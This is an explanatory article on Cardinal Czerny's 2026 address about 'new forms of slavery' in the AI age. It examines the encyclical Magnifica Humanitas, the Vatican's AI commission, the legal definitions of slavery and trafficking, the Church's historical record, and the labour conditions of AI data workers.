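# Cardinal Czerny's warning of "new forms of slavery" in the AI age

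## The address, the speaker and the encyclical it draws on

On 23 November 2026 Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Jesuit who coordinates the Vatican's commission on artificial intelligence, gave an address in Rome titled "Breaking the Chains of New Forms of Slavery in the Age of AI". He spoke at a study day on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), which deals with protecting the human person in the time of AI. The address's title echoes a heading in the encyclical. As far as the reports show, Czerny spoke mostly about how to educate young people who are growing up with AI, not about slavery. Lawyers use the word "slavery" only for the condition of a person over whom others exercise the powers of an owner, and the reported remarks don't connect Czerny's use of the word to that definition.

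### The study day at the Lateran

The Gloria Crucis chair, an interdisciplinary teaching post, organised the day at the Pontifical Lateran University. Czerny opened with a question he saw at the root of the encyclical: what choices do we want to make to build our future? He said education is a privileged place for forming people who want to build that future together. He asked his listeners, as citizens and as believers, whether they were looking towards a world that tries to prove it has no need of God or towards a city of peace.

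He then offered three ideas for educating the whole person. The first was intellectual humility, because a machine-written summary can make readers wrongly think they have mastered a subject that takes patience and effort to learn. The second was love for truth, which Czerny described as a common good that does not belong to people with power or influence. The third was a desire for peace, which he contrasted with using knowledge to manipulate people and wage ideological wars.

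Isabella Piro reported the address the same day, in Italian, for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Zazoom's *Czerny* (2026), a copy on an Italian aggregator, carries her opening lines. The fullest account is El Catolicismo's *Czerny*, a Spanish version of the Vatican News report that covers the talk theme by theme. El Catolicismo, a news site of the archdiocese of Bogotá, ran it on 24 November. No full text of the address appears to be public, so people who were not in the hall know it only through a single news summary with some quoted phrases. Czerny may well have said things about slavery that the summary leaves out.

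The story reached the English-speaking world through Catholic Culture's 25 November item, headlined *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*, which linked to the Italian report and added a two-sentence editor's note. The note mentions slavery only in giving the title of the address, and describes the remarks as being about the formation of young people. The word also appears only once in the longer Spanish account, again in the address's title. On present evidence, then, the "warning" in the headline is based only on the title of the address.

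The Italian title, "Spezzare le catene della nuova schiavitù nell'era dell'IA", uses the singular, "the new slavery", and so does the Spanish. Catholic Culture made it plural, which matches the English heading in the encyclical. The difference may mean nothing, but a singular "new slavery" could be a metaphor for one condition, such as letting machines do one's thinking, whereas "new forms of slavery" leads a reader to expect a list of abuses.

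### Czerny and his present title

Czerny was born in 1946 in Brno, in what was then Czechoslovakia. His mother, a Catholic with Jewish ancestors, had survived the concentration camp at Terezín, according to Fordham University's *Cardinal Michael Czerny, SJ*. The family fled as refugees and settled in Montréal when he was two. According to his official biography, the Holy See Press Office's *CZERNY Card. Michael, S.I*, he joined the Jesuits in 1963, became a priest in 1973 and took an interdisciplinary doctorate in human sciences, social thought and theology at the University of Chicago in 1978. A year later he founded a Jesuit centre for faith and social justice in Toronto. He later worked for human rights in Central America and with people with HIV/AIDS in Africa.

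From 2017, Czerny was under-secretary of the migrants and refugees section of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department that handles poverty, migration, labour and the environment. He took over the whole department on an interim basis at the start of 2022, and Pope Francis made him its prefect, or head, that April, Catholic News Agency reported. With this background, he could have said a lot about exploited workers.

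Czerny is now the department's prefect emeritus. On 30 June 2026 the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced that Leo XIV had appointed Sister Alessandra Smerilli, then the department's secretary, as prefect from 1 September. Czerny turned 80 on 18 July, the age at which cardinals usually retire, according to Rome Reports' *Pope Leo XIV once again appoints a woman as Prefect*.

Outlets disagree about Czerny's position on the AI commission. Catholic Culture calls him its president, and a directory of Church offices, GCatholic's *Interdicastery Commission on Articificial Intelligence* (2026), dates his presidency from 12 May 2026. An October report from an Austrian agency, Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, describes him as its coordinator. Vatican News used both titles within a few days. Its article of 20 November, which appeared as El Pregonero's *Cardenal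 Czerny* (2026), calls him "president", while its account of the Lateran address calls him "coordinator".

"Coordinator" is the correct title for Czerny. The commission's founding decree provides for no president and assigns coordination to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, without naming an individual. According to *Pope Leo XIV*, the dicastery's page about the commission, Smerilli, who succeeded Czerny as prefect, has delegated the coordination to him, and he had led the work from the start.

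### The commission

Leo XIV approved the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence in an audience with Czerny on 3 May 2026. Czerny recorded the decision in a decree dated 12 May, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), which the Vatican published on 16 May, nine days before the encyclical. The commission's legal basis is an article in *Praedicate Evangelium*, the constitution of the Roman Curia (the Vatican's central administration). The article allows the head of one dicastery, or department, to set up a joint commission on matters that involve several dicasteries and require "mutual and frequent consultation" (Chicago Catholic, *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Vatican departments had already worked together on AI. Two of them issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence,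 in January 2025. But the commission is the first single body to coordinate the Church's work on the subject, according to Fortune (2026).

Seven institutions belong to it, and the head of each appoints a representative. Four are the dicasteries for Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication. The other three are the pontifical academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which administers Vatican City, attend as observers. Each term as coordinator lasts one year. Czerny's old department has the first term, which may be renewed, and the pope will then give the role to one of the member institutions.

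The commission first met on 17 June at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. Czerny, who was still prefect, opened by noting the unprecedented pace of AI development, its effect on human dignity, the growing dialogue between the Church and the technology sector, and the response to the encyclical. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the participants broadly agreed that the commission could coordinate the Vatican's own thinking about and use of AI, and serve as a point of reference for the many Church initiatives in the field. As first steps, they discussed mapping what already existed, collecting themes and doing some work on guidelines for the Holy See.

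Half a year later, in a December interview with the news agency Rome Reports, Czerny was still saying "we are just beginning". InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) summarises the interview, in which he gave the commission three aims: to coordinate the Vatican's existing efforts, to help draft guidelines on the use of AI, and to engage with people interested in the encyclical. The group meets about once a month. It plans a website and wants to contact dioceses in different countries to learn what they are already doing. The planned guidelines have grown in scope since June, as Czerny now hopes to propose them to local churches as well, for use by administrators, priests and lay Catholics.

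The decree grants little formal power. It charges the coordinating institution with helping the members collaborate and exchange information about their AI projects, "including policies on its use within the Holy See". Fortune reported that the mandate included setting such policies, but the decree mentions only sharing information about them. It grants no power to issue binding rules, or to investigate or penalise anyone, inside the Church or outside it. Vatican City State, the territory that the Governorate runs, has separate AI guidelines, which took effect by decree on 1 January 2025. The Governorate appointed a commission of five officials from the legal, telecommunications and security offices to help put them into practice.

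Czerny's commission can therefore do little directly about forced labour or trafficking. It can speak publicly, and Czerny has done so on more than education. In October he told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that stricter rules for AI were indispensable, Kathpress reported. He found it remarkable that the heads of the big AI companies were themselves warning of the risks. Except perhaps for some nuclear physicists, he could think of hardly any precedent for people so deeply involved being among the first to raise the alarm. At a European forum on AI on 19 November, four days before the Lateran address, he argued that people who govern the technology should stay close to the communities it affects, because only from that position can they understand what is changing in work, communication and education.

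### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. Encyclicals are papal teaching documents, not legislation. Catholics are expected to give them serious weight, but no company or state has to obey them. Leo addresses this one to Catholics, other Christians and "all men and women of goodwill" (paragraph 16). He places it in the tradition of Catholic social teaching that began with *Rerum Novarum*, which Leo XIII published in 1891. This teaching, which he calls Social Doctrine, is the Church's body of thought on work, the economy, politics and justice.

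Leo frames his argument with two biblical building projects. At Babel, people built a tower without God, using one language and one technology, and ended up scattered. In Jerusalem after the exile, Nehemiah gave each family a section of the ruined wall to rebuild. Leo uses these stories to argue that people must choose what to build with technology, rather than simply accept or reject it. He holds that technology is never neutral in practice, because it takes on the character of those who "devise, finance, regulate and use it" (9). He observes that private companies, often transnational ones with more resources than many governments, now drive its development (5). In the same paragraph he calls for adequate regulation, but says the issue goes beyond it.

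Czerny was one of the speakers when the pope presented the letter on 25 May. Before the event, SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) listed the others as Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the Vatican's head of doctrine; two women scholars in political theology and Catholic social thought; and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic known for his research on how neural networks work internally.

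Czerny (2026), in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, built his May speech on three expressions. Under "ingenuity" he praised AI as one of the great accomplishments of human intelligence and said that its direction "is not written into the technology itself". Under "consciousness and conscience", which are one word in Italian, he treated whether advanced AI systems might be conscious as a serious and open question, more philosophical than technical. Under "care" he discussed the energy that AI consumes and then education, on which, he said, care for the future decisively depends. Education here means forming people who can use powerful tools "while maintaining inner freedom" and keep their critical judgement amid vast amounts of information. Much of the November address already appears in that passage. The word "slavery" does not occur in the May speech, although Czerny did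 warn that AI could concentrate power and leave behind people who are already on the margins.

The encyclical has an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion. The first two chapters set out the history and principles of Catholic social teaching. Chapter three covers technology and dominance. Chapter four, subtitled "Truth, work, freedom", has a part on each of these subjects. Chapter five covers war and the "civilization of love".

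The part on truth treats truth as a common good and covers democracy, the media, "an educational alliance for the digital age" and the central role of schools. The part on work covers the value of work itself, unemployment, an economy that values dignity, and the prospects of families and young people. The part on freedom, titled "Protecting freedom against dependencies and commercialization", has two sub-headings, "Dependencies and societal control" and "Breaking the chains of new forms of slavery".

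Czerny took his title from the encyclical's part on freedom, but the content Vatican News reported is closer to the part on truth, which discusses schools. His third theme, peace, belongs more to chapter five, which has a section on the need to "disarm words". The reported address drew very little on the part on work, where readers might first look for a discussion of exploited labour.

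## What counts as slavery, in law and in the encyclical

To learn what "slavery" means in Czerny's title, readers have to turn to the part of the encyclical he took it from. Leo uses the word there for several different things. Some are crimes under international treaties, some may be crimes, depending on facts he doesn't give, and at least one isn't slavery in any legal sense. The legal definitions come from four treaties that governments agreed between 1926 and 2000, and they are narrower than the everyday meaning.

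### Four treaties

The oldest definition is the one for slavery itself. The United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), the official text that reprints the 1926 agreement, defines it as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". States no longer let anyone own a person, but Jean Allain explains in *Slavery Convention*, a 2017 introductory note for the UN, that the definition still applies because it covers "status or condition". A status exists in law and a condition exists in fact, so people can be slaves in fact in a country whose law forbids it. International courts now accept that reading. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted it in 2016, in a case about workers on a Brazilian ranch.

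It is harder to say which powers count. In March 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of lawyers, historians and campaigners, adopted *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* to settle this. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Inter-American Court relied on them in the Brazilian case. The guidelines' central idea is possession. An owner can use, sell, lend, bequeath or destroy a thing only because the owner already controls it, so anyone judging a case of alleged slavery should look first for that kind of control over the person. The control must significantly deprive the person of liberty for a period whose end they can't foresee, and the controller must intend to exploit them. Allain, who brought the group together, described this control more plainly in the Northern Ireland Assembly briefing paper *Human Trafficking* as what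 would amount to possession if the person were a thing.

Slavery doesn't require physical force. The Research Network lists withholding identity papers, blocking a person's access to the authorities and forcing a marriage among the possible signs of control. It also treats low or no pay, and profit from someone's work, as evidence, but these prove slavery only where there is control amounting to possession. The definition excludes employers' legitimate decisions about managing their workers. Appeal judges at the Cambodian tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes reasoned similarly in the case of Kaing Guek Eav, who ran a prison for the regime. In a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces, they held that enslavement requires "a substantial degree of control over the victim". They looked for evidence that someone had turned the victim into a commodity.

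The second treaty, the Supplementary Convention of 1956, deals with four "institutions and practices similar to slavery":

- Debt bondage: a debtor pledges labour as security for a debt, and either the creditor doesn't credit the fair value of the work against it or nobody has fixed how long the work will last and what it will be.
- Serfdom: a tenant has to live and work on someone else's land and isn't free to change that status.
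- Servile marriage: a family gives a woman in marriage for payment without her having the right to refuse, or her husband's side can transfer her to another man or pass her on when her husband dies.
- Child exploitation: parents or a guardian hand over someone under 18 so that another person can exploit the child or the child's labour.

Each of these is also slavery where the control amounts to possession. Drafts of the treaty used the word "servitude" instead of the current clumsy name. According to Allain, the negotiators dropped the word because they wanted to let states end the four practices "progressively and as soon as possible", and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had already promised in 1948 that nobody would be held in servitude.

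A 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the UN's labour agency, separately defines forced labour as work or service that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not offered voluntarily. The exceptions include military conscription and some prison labour. Forced labour can become slavery, but much of it involves no control amounting to possession.

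Trafficking, the subject of the Palermo Protocol of 2000, is a process, whereas slavery and forced labour are conditions in which people live and work. The offence has three elements: an act, such as recruiting, transporting, harbouring or receiving a person; a means, such as force, fraud or abuse of someone's vulnerability; and the purpose of exploitation. Exploitation includes sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery, practices similar to slavery, servitude and the removal of organs. If the victim is under 18, prosecutors need not prove the means. The victim need not cross a border, and the crime is complete even if police intervene before the exploitation starts.

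### A set of questions

The Research Network recommends asking about slavery first, then moving down to the lesser categories, and going by what actually happens between the people involved, whatever their contract calls it. Trafficking needs a separate question, since it can accompany any of the others. A claim that some practice is slavery can then go through five questions:

1. Does anyone control this person as an owner controls a thing, taking away their liberty with no end in sight in order to exploit them? If so, it is slavery.
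2. Does the situation match debt bondage, serfdom, servile marriage or the handing over of a child for exploitation? If so, it is a practice similar to slavery.
3. Does anyone exact work or service from this person by threatening a penalty, without the person's free offer? If so, it is forced labour.
4. Did anyone recruit, move, harbour or receive this person, by force, fraud or abuse of vulnerability, in order to exploit them? If so, it is trafficking. For a child, leave out the part about means.
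5. If every answer is no, what other wrong is it, and which law covers it?

The last question matters as much as the others because much bad treatment fits none of the four categories but is still illegal, or ought to be.

Three invented cases show how the questions work. In the first, a woman packs orders in a warehouse for a wage that barely covers her rent. Her shifts are long and her supervisor is a bully, but she can resign on Friday and collect her last pay. Her employer manages her but doesn't possess her, and she owes him nothing. She may stay because every other job in town is as bad, which does constrain her freedom, but her employer isn't threatening to penalize her for leaving. Nobody tricked her into the job. The answer to the first four questions is no, and her complaint belongs under minimum-wage, safety or bullying law.

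A man might borrow from a recruiter to get a job abroad, where his employer keeps his passport until he repays the loan. The employer also adds monthly charges for food and a bed, so the debt grows while he works. This is very probably debt bondage, because his work isn't reducing the debt at a fair rate and nobody has set an end date. It is also forced labour if he stays because he would lose his papers by leaving. If the recruiter lied about the terms in order to exploit him, it is trafficking. The withheld passport counts as a sign of possession, but to decide whether this is slavery, a court would also want to know whether he can leave the premises, call the police, or refuse when the employer lends him to a friend.

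Officials have found forced labour where the worker was not locked in. *Fake jobs and the Skilled Worker Visa*, an article by the British legal charity ATLEU, quotes a Home Office decision on a former care worker, "MS". MS's visa sponsor told MS to find cash-in-hand jobs and hand over money, and threatened to have the visa cancelled if MS refused. The Home Office called that threat the "menace of a penalty".

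The third case is a boy of 15 who spends six hours a night on a video app and fails whenever he tries to stop. The company profits from him, and profiting from a person is one of the owner's powers on the Research Network's list. But it counts only where somebody already possesses the person, and the company can't stop him from going out, calling the police or giving the phone to his mother. His parents haven't handed him over to anyone. Even if his scrolling is a service to advertisers, nobody threatens him with a penalty for stopping. Nor is this trafficking. A prosecutor needn't prove force or fraud when the victim is a child, but must still prove a purpose of exploitation, and holding someone's attention to sell advertisements isn't exploitation as the Palermo Protocol uses the term. So "slavery" is a metaphor here for a person who has lost command of himself. Christian writers have used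 it this way since Paul's letter to the Romans, and it would suit the singular "new slavery" of Czerny's Italian title. The boy may still be suffering serious harm, but the remedy would have to come from consumer law or child protection.

### "Modern slavery" and the figure of 50 million

None of the four treaties contains the phrase "modern slavery". The United Nations' *Modern slavery is on the rise* describes it as an umbrella term, undefined in law, for practices such as forced labour, debt bondage, forced marriage and trafficking. In all of them, a person can't refuse or leave because of threats, violence, deception or abuse of power. Britain and Australia use the phrase in legislation, as the Ethical Trading Initiative's *What is modern slavery* notes. Catholic bodies also use it. Rachel Westerby (2026), in *Trafficking and Modern Slavery*, an explainer for the International Catholic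 Migration Commission, groups five kinds of abuse under the term and says about 50 million people are affected.

That number comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the ILO, the human rights group Walk Free and the IOM, the UN's migration agency. They estimated that 49.6 million people, or nearly one in every 150, were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. Private actors imposed 86 per cent of the forced labour, including 6.3 million cases of forced commercial sexual exploitation. States imposed the rest, often through abuse of prison labour or conscription.

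Nobody can count such people directly, and the three organisations judged no single source reliable enough. They combined 68 nationally representative household surveys on forced labour and 75 on forced marriage with anonymised records of trafficking victims the IOM and its partners had helped. The result is an extrapolation, and household surveys are a poor way to find people who are kept hidden. Anti-Slavery International's *The Global Estimates* still calls the figures the best data available, which is probably right.

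The most common form of coercion was deliberately withholding wages, which 36 per cent of people in forced labour experienced. The conclusion about the warehouse worker would reverse if her employer were holding three months of her pay and she would lose it by leaving, because she would no longer be free to quit in the relevant sense. One in five experienced abuse of vulnerability through threats of dismissal, which the ILO, Walk Free and IOM also counted as coercion. Here it is hard to separate forced labour from a harsh labour market, and reasonable people could draw the line in different places.

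The total doesn't show that there are 50 million slaves in the sense of the 1926 treaty, because almost half of it is forced marriage and it doesn't separately count people under control amounting to possession. The data are from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show anything about the AI boom. Forced marriage accounts for 6.6 million of the 9.3 million increase between 2016 and 2021. Walk Free's *Global findings* still gives the 2021 figure. New estimates have come out every five years, so the next should appear in 2027.

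### How Leo uses the word

Leo XIV doesn't define slavery in paragraphs 172 to 179, and his vocabulary shifts as he goes.

| Paragraph | Subject | Leo's wording | Legal category, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | Debt that keeps whole peoples dependent | "akin to slavery" | None: the treaties protect persons, not nations |
| 173 | Low-paid work that AI systems depend on | "forms of servitude" | Forced labour, if someone exacts the work by threats |
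| 173 | Children crushing minerals | "forms of servitude" | Depends on who put them to work and how; child labour law applies anyway |
| 173, 175 | Trafficking with the help of digital platforms | "a contemporary form of slavery" | Trafficking, and sometimes slavery |
| 178 | Taking health and other data from poor regions | "colonialism" | None |

He uses the word "slavery" more carefully in the text than in his heading. In paragraph 172 he writes that a certain mentality "tolerates relationships of subordination akin to slavery", so he compares the debts of nations to slavery without quite equating them. He uses "akin" again in paragraph 175, where he likens tolerating trafficking today to the sin of people who once concealed and justified slavery. He calls trafficking itself slavery outright, but he doesn't use the word for addiction to apps or mass surveillance. He discusses those under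 a separate sub-heading, in paragraphs 170 and 171, in terms of addiction, control and weakened freedom. In paragraph 179, on remedies, he uses the precise term "forced labor".

Leo traces all the items on his list to the view of a person as "an object to be manipulated or a resource to be optimized" (172). That is close to the legal idea of treating a person as a possession, which explains why the word "slavery" seemed natural to him. But the legal test concerns what one person can actually do to another, while Leo is concerned with how people with power regard everyone else. A company that thinks of its workers as units of output but can't stop any of them from leaving has already done wrong by Leo's standard, but a court would have no slavery case to try.

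Allain recounts that in 1966 members of the UN's Economic and Social Council tried to have apartheid and colonialism equated with slavery or with practices similar to it. They failed, but their attempt introduced the phrase "slavery-like practice", which officials soon confused with the defined legal term. Leo's paragraph on data colonialism appears under a heading about slavery but does not formally equate colonialism with slavery or similar practices. A reader who sees only the heading could easily miss the difference.

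### Whether stretching the word does harm

Paragraph 175, where Leo calls trafficking slavery, is an example of a trend that has troubled specialists in trafficking law for years. Janie Chuang (2017) named the trend in *Exploitation Creep and the Unmaking of Human Trafficking Law*, first published in print in 2014. As the journal editors explain in their *Introduction to Symposium on Janie A. Chuang* (2015), the US government and influential campaign groups first treat all forced labour as trafficking, even where nobody has moved anybody, and then describe all trafficking as slavery. Karen Bravo (2015), in *A Crossroads in the Fight Against Human Trafficking*, a reply to Chuang, sets out the two things that Chuang thinks made this possible: the drafters of the Palermo Protocol deliberately left its definition vague, and campaigners discovered how well the word "slavery" worked on the public.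 In Chuang's account, the US government then turned this way of winning popular support into the main way of presenting the whole problem.

Calling a serious wrong "slavery" can reduce the number of people who get help. Chuang, in a passage that Bravo quotes, writes of the "under-inclusiveness that the slavery claim promotes". An official who expects chains and beatings may turn away a care worker whose sponsor only threatened to cancel a visa. Chuang also sees the opposite danger, that trafficking law will expand to cover exploitation in general and lose its focus.

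The UN's experience supports the second worry. A UN working group on "contemporary forms of slavery" sat from 1974 to 2006, and Allain lists the subjects it took up: female genital mutilation, honour killings, street children, detained juveniles and incest. Hardly any of these grave matters involves an owner's powers over a person. By the end of the century, he writes, the loose diplomatic phrases had overshadowed the treaties, which were almost unused. The treaties came back into use only when the drafters of the International Criminal Court's statute in 1998 and the Palermo Protocol in 2000 returned to the old terms.

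The sociologist Julia O'Connell Davidson raises a different objection in her 2015 book *Modern Slavery*. She argues that when campaigners single out the cruelty of individual criminals as slavery, the restraints that governments impose look acceptable by comparison. One example is a visa that ties a migrant to one employer. Her objection applies less to Leo than to most, since he also blames supply chains, investors and business models.

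Defenders of a wider usage reply, with good evidence, that narrow definitions have hidden real servitude. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Siwa-Akofa Siliadin, a Togolese teenager who had worked for years as an unpaid maid for a couple in Paris. The court found servitude and forced labour but not slavery, because the couple had never had a "genuine right of legal ownership" over her. Nobody in Europe could now meet that standard, however badly treated, because no European country's law allows one person to own another.

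In a similar British case from last month, described in Freedom United's *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy*, a Pakistani man, "Ali", borrowed £22,000 from relatives and paid it to an agent for a care home job that didn't exist. Officials running the scheme that identifies victims of modern slavery said he didn't qualify. He went to court, and the Home Office conceded that it had taken "an unduly narrow approach to the concept of exploitation". It will now recognise financial exploitation of this kind as modern slavery. The High Court has also read the British statute broadly. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *The breadth of exploitation under the Modern Slavery Act* (2026), it held that exploitation can include organ trafficking even if the victim gets no reward. The claimant was a Nigerian man whose trafficker had forced him to give up a kidney.

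These cases don't all support the same conclusion. In Siliadin's case the judges required legal title, a mistake the possession test corrects without stretching the meaning of "slavery". Ali, by contrast, wasn't possessed by anybody, and nobody in the story was making him work. He was the victim of a fraud, and he needed the label of slavery victim because Britain's support scheme was open only to people who had it. The government chose to widen the label, but it could also offer other routes to justice, and to some extent it does. Britain's new labour inspectorate said in August that it may prosecute under the Fraud Act where serious exploitation falls below the threshold for slavery (Business Quarter, *Fair Work Agency expands exploitation enforcement powers*, 2026). That seems the sounder approach, because investigators can then punish a swindler without having to prove slavery.

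Nobody will lose a benefit or go to prison because Leo calls a practice slavery, though, and he can reasonably use the word broadly as a moral appeal. Readers go wrong when they treat his heading as a finding of fact about every practice listed beneath it.

### The Church's own record

Leo uses so heavy a word as "slavery" because of the Church's own history. Popes, he writes, intervened several times to "regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation", including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels" (176). Church institutions owned slaves, and the Church did not condemn slavery formally and universally until the nineteenth century. Leo calls this "a wound in Christian memory" and asks pardon for it in the Church's name. If Catholics don't want to apologise again one day, he concludes, they must denounce trafficking now and support efforts to prevent it and to free and rehabilitate its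 victims (177). Without such reflection, he warns, digital power could lead to "new atrocities" as shameful as the old (174).

The historical part of this argument is largely sound, with some odd gaps. Leo's footnote cites four papal bulls, and two of them are as bad as he suggests. In *Dum Diversas* (1452), Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to conquer Muslims and pagans and reduce them to perpetual slavery. He confirmed that grant in *Romanus Pontifex* (1455), as the Portuguese advanced down the African coast. But *Sicut Dudum* (1435) doesn't fit well with these two. Eugene IV wrote it to protect Canary Islanders who had become Christians, and he ordered their captors to free them on pain of excommunication. Arguably, a pope who protects converts is regulating the enslavement of everyone else, and Leo may mean that. Even so, anyone who knows the bull only from the footnote will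 get the wrong impression of it.

He also leaves out the most famous papal text on the other side, *Sublimis Deus* (1537), in which Paul III declared that the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, and any peoples Christians might later discover, must keep their liberty and property even if they were not Christians. The bull supports Leo's claim that the Church continuously affirmed human dignity, which is very hard to reconcile with *Dum Diversas*. But it also weakens the excuse he offers a few lines earlier, when he cautions against judging the past as though later moral criteria "had always been available", because it had already set out the relevant criterion. Eleven years after issuing it, Paul III allowed people in Rome to buy and keep slaves.

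The Church's delay was, if anything, worse than the encyclical conveys. Slave traders carried an estimated 12.5 million people out of Africa between 1501 and 1866, according to Allain, so almost the entire Atlantic trade took place between the bulls of the 1450s and the Church's full condemnation of slavery. The European powers declared at Vienna in 1815 that they wanted to abolish the trade, 24 years before Gregory XVI condemned it in an apostolic letter as "inhuman" and "unworthy of the Christian name" (Justin McLellan, *Pope Leo calls to 'disarm' AI in major document*, 2026). Bishop John England of Charleston still assured Americans that the pope had condemned the trade and not slavery as it existed in the southern states. As late as 1866, Leo XIV admits in a footnote to the encyclical, the Vatican's doctrinal office was separating moral from immoral aspects of slavery. Leo XIII finally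 condemned the institution in a letter to the bishops of Brazil dated 5 May 1888. Eight days later, Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

Earlier popes had apologised, but less directly. John Paul II apologised in Cameroon and Senegal for the part Christians had played in slavery, and in 2023 the Vatican repudiated the "Doctrine of Discovery", which Church authorities had used to justify slavery. McLellan thinks Leo's request for pardon goes further because he speaks for the Church as an institution and does so in a formal teaching document.

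Leo's conclusion is harder to judge than his history. The popes of the 1450s knew they were dealing with slavery, because their bulls used the word, but they wrongly thought it was permissible. Today hardly anybody defends slavery, but people disagree about which conditions count as slavery. So the Church's record gives Catholics good reason to distrust their ease with cheap services whose workers they never see, but it doesn't help them decide whether a particular content moderator or miner is a slave, a forced labourer or a badly paid employee. To decide that, they need to know about the workers' wages, debts and passports, and what happens to those who try to leave.

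## Data workers and miners behind AI systems

In paragraph 173 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI relies on millions of unseen people who label data, train models and moderate content, and that many of them are young, predominantly women, and earn minimal wages. He also writes that children and adolescents crush ore for the metals in computer hardware. The paragraph has no footnotes. Investigations from 2025 and 2026 support most of what he writes about data workers, though his "millions" needs some interpretation. Children do crush ore, as he writes, but he has probably named the wrong mineral.

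### From AI company to worker

AI systems learn from examples, and people have to prepare many of them. A labeller might draw a box around every pedestrian in thousands of street photographs so that a self-driving car's software learns to recognise people. An answer rater reads two chatbot replies to the same question and marks the better one, and developers use many of these choices to adjust the model. A content moderator checks a queue of posts against the platform's rules and removes each one, leaves it up or passes it to someone senior. These jobs overlap, because moderators also train automated filters and review their mistakes, according to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*.

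AI and social media companies buy much of this work from other firms. Some are outsourcing companies, which hire staff to work shifts in an office. Sama, based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, has had contracts with Meta, OpenAI and others, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. Others run online platforms such as Remotasks, part of the American company Scale AI. People log in and take whatever tasks are available, with little job security and no social protection.

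In both arrangements, the company at the top can shape the work in detail without employing the people who do it. Software often supervises the workers. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency based on more than 35 expert interviews, describes systems that continuously measure and observe workers and can affect their pay and workload. The client also decides whether the jobs exist. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep.

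It is hard to establish how many people do data work. AFP (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Grand View Research that data labelling was a $3.8 billion market in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that Nairobi moderators put their pay at 60,000 shillings, or $414, a month. At that rate, $3.8 billion would pay about 765,000 full-time workers for a year, and fewer once contractors had kept a share. The market estimate is rough and probably leaves out most moderation. Even so, "millions" makes sense mainly if it includes people who label occasionally alongside other work. There seem to be many of them in Nairobi. When 404 Media's reporter mentioned an interview with a data labeller to an Uber driver, the driver said she did labelling too.

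Leo's description of the workers as "predominantly women" is harder to support. Nobody seems to have established that women are the majority worldwide, and their share probably differs between a call centre in Bogotá and an online platform in Nairobi.

### Conditions in four countries

The most detailed recent investigation is *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the human rights organisation Equidem. Its researchers interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines between August and October 2024. Of these, 42 worked for contractors of Meta, 24 for contractors of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and 17 for contractors of OpenAI. Many had short contracts or none. Some described abrupt dismissals and said managers forced them to work unpaid overtime to meet client targets they weren't allowed to see.

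A moderator in Colombia told Equidem that he handled 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift and had 7 to 12 seconds for each. Even at 12 seconds each, 1,000 cases would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either he spent much of the shift on other things or one of the figures is wrong. But if he spread 1,000 cases over eight full hours, he would have only 29 seconds for each, which is very little time to judge a video of a killing.

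In *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business, Equidem investigator Eiffel Abedin writes that data workers often face schedules of 18 to 20 hours a day. Nobody could keep that up for long, so the figure probably describes the worst days before a deadline. His other claims, including compulsory unpaid training and the loss of a whole bonus for taking sick leave, are easier to believe.

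Workers told Equidem about insomnia, panic, depression and suicidal thoughts, and one had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. Some supervisors threatened people who spent more than an hour and a half a week on wellbeing breaks. Confidentiality agreements made it harder to report abuse or get treatment. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an Equidem survey in which 76 workers reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. Fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed, since one person can report several incidents. A Spanish court recognised one moderator's trauma as a work injury, and Colombia's labour ministry investigated conditions at the contractor Teleperformance.

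According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), OpenAI said it had looked into Equidem's claims and found no evidence for them, and Meta said it requires contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock. Meta's reply is compatible with what the workers described, because supervisors can punish workers for using counselling that the contract requires. OpenAI's reply contradicts Equidem's claims, but only 17 of the interviewees worked for its contractors, so OpenAI and Equidem could both be partly right.

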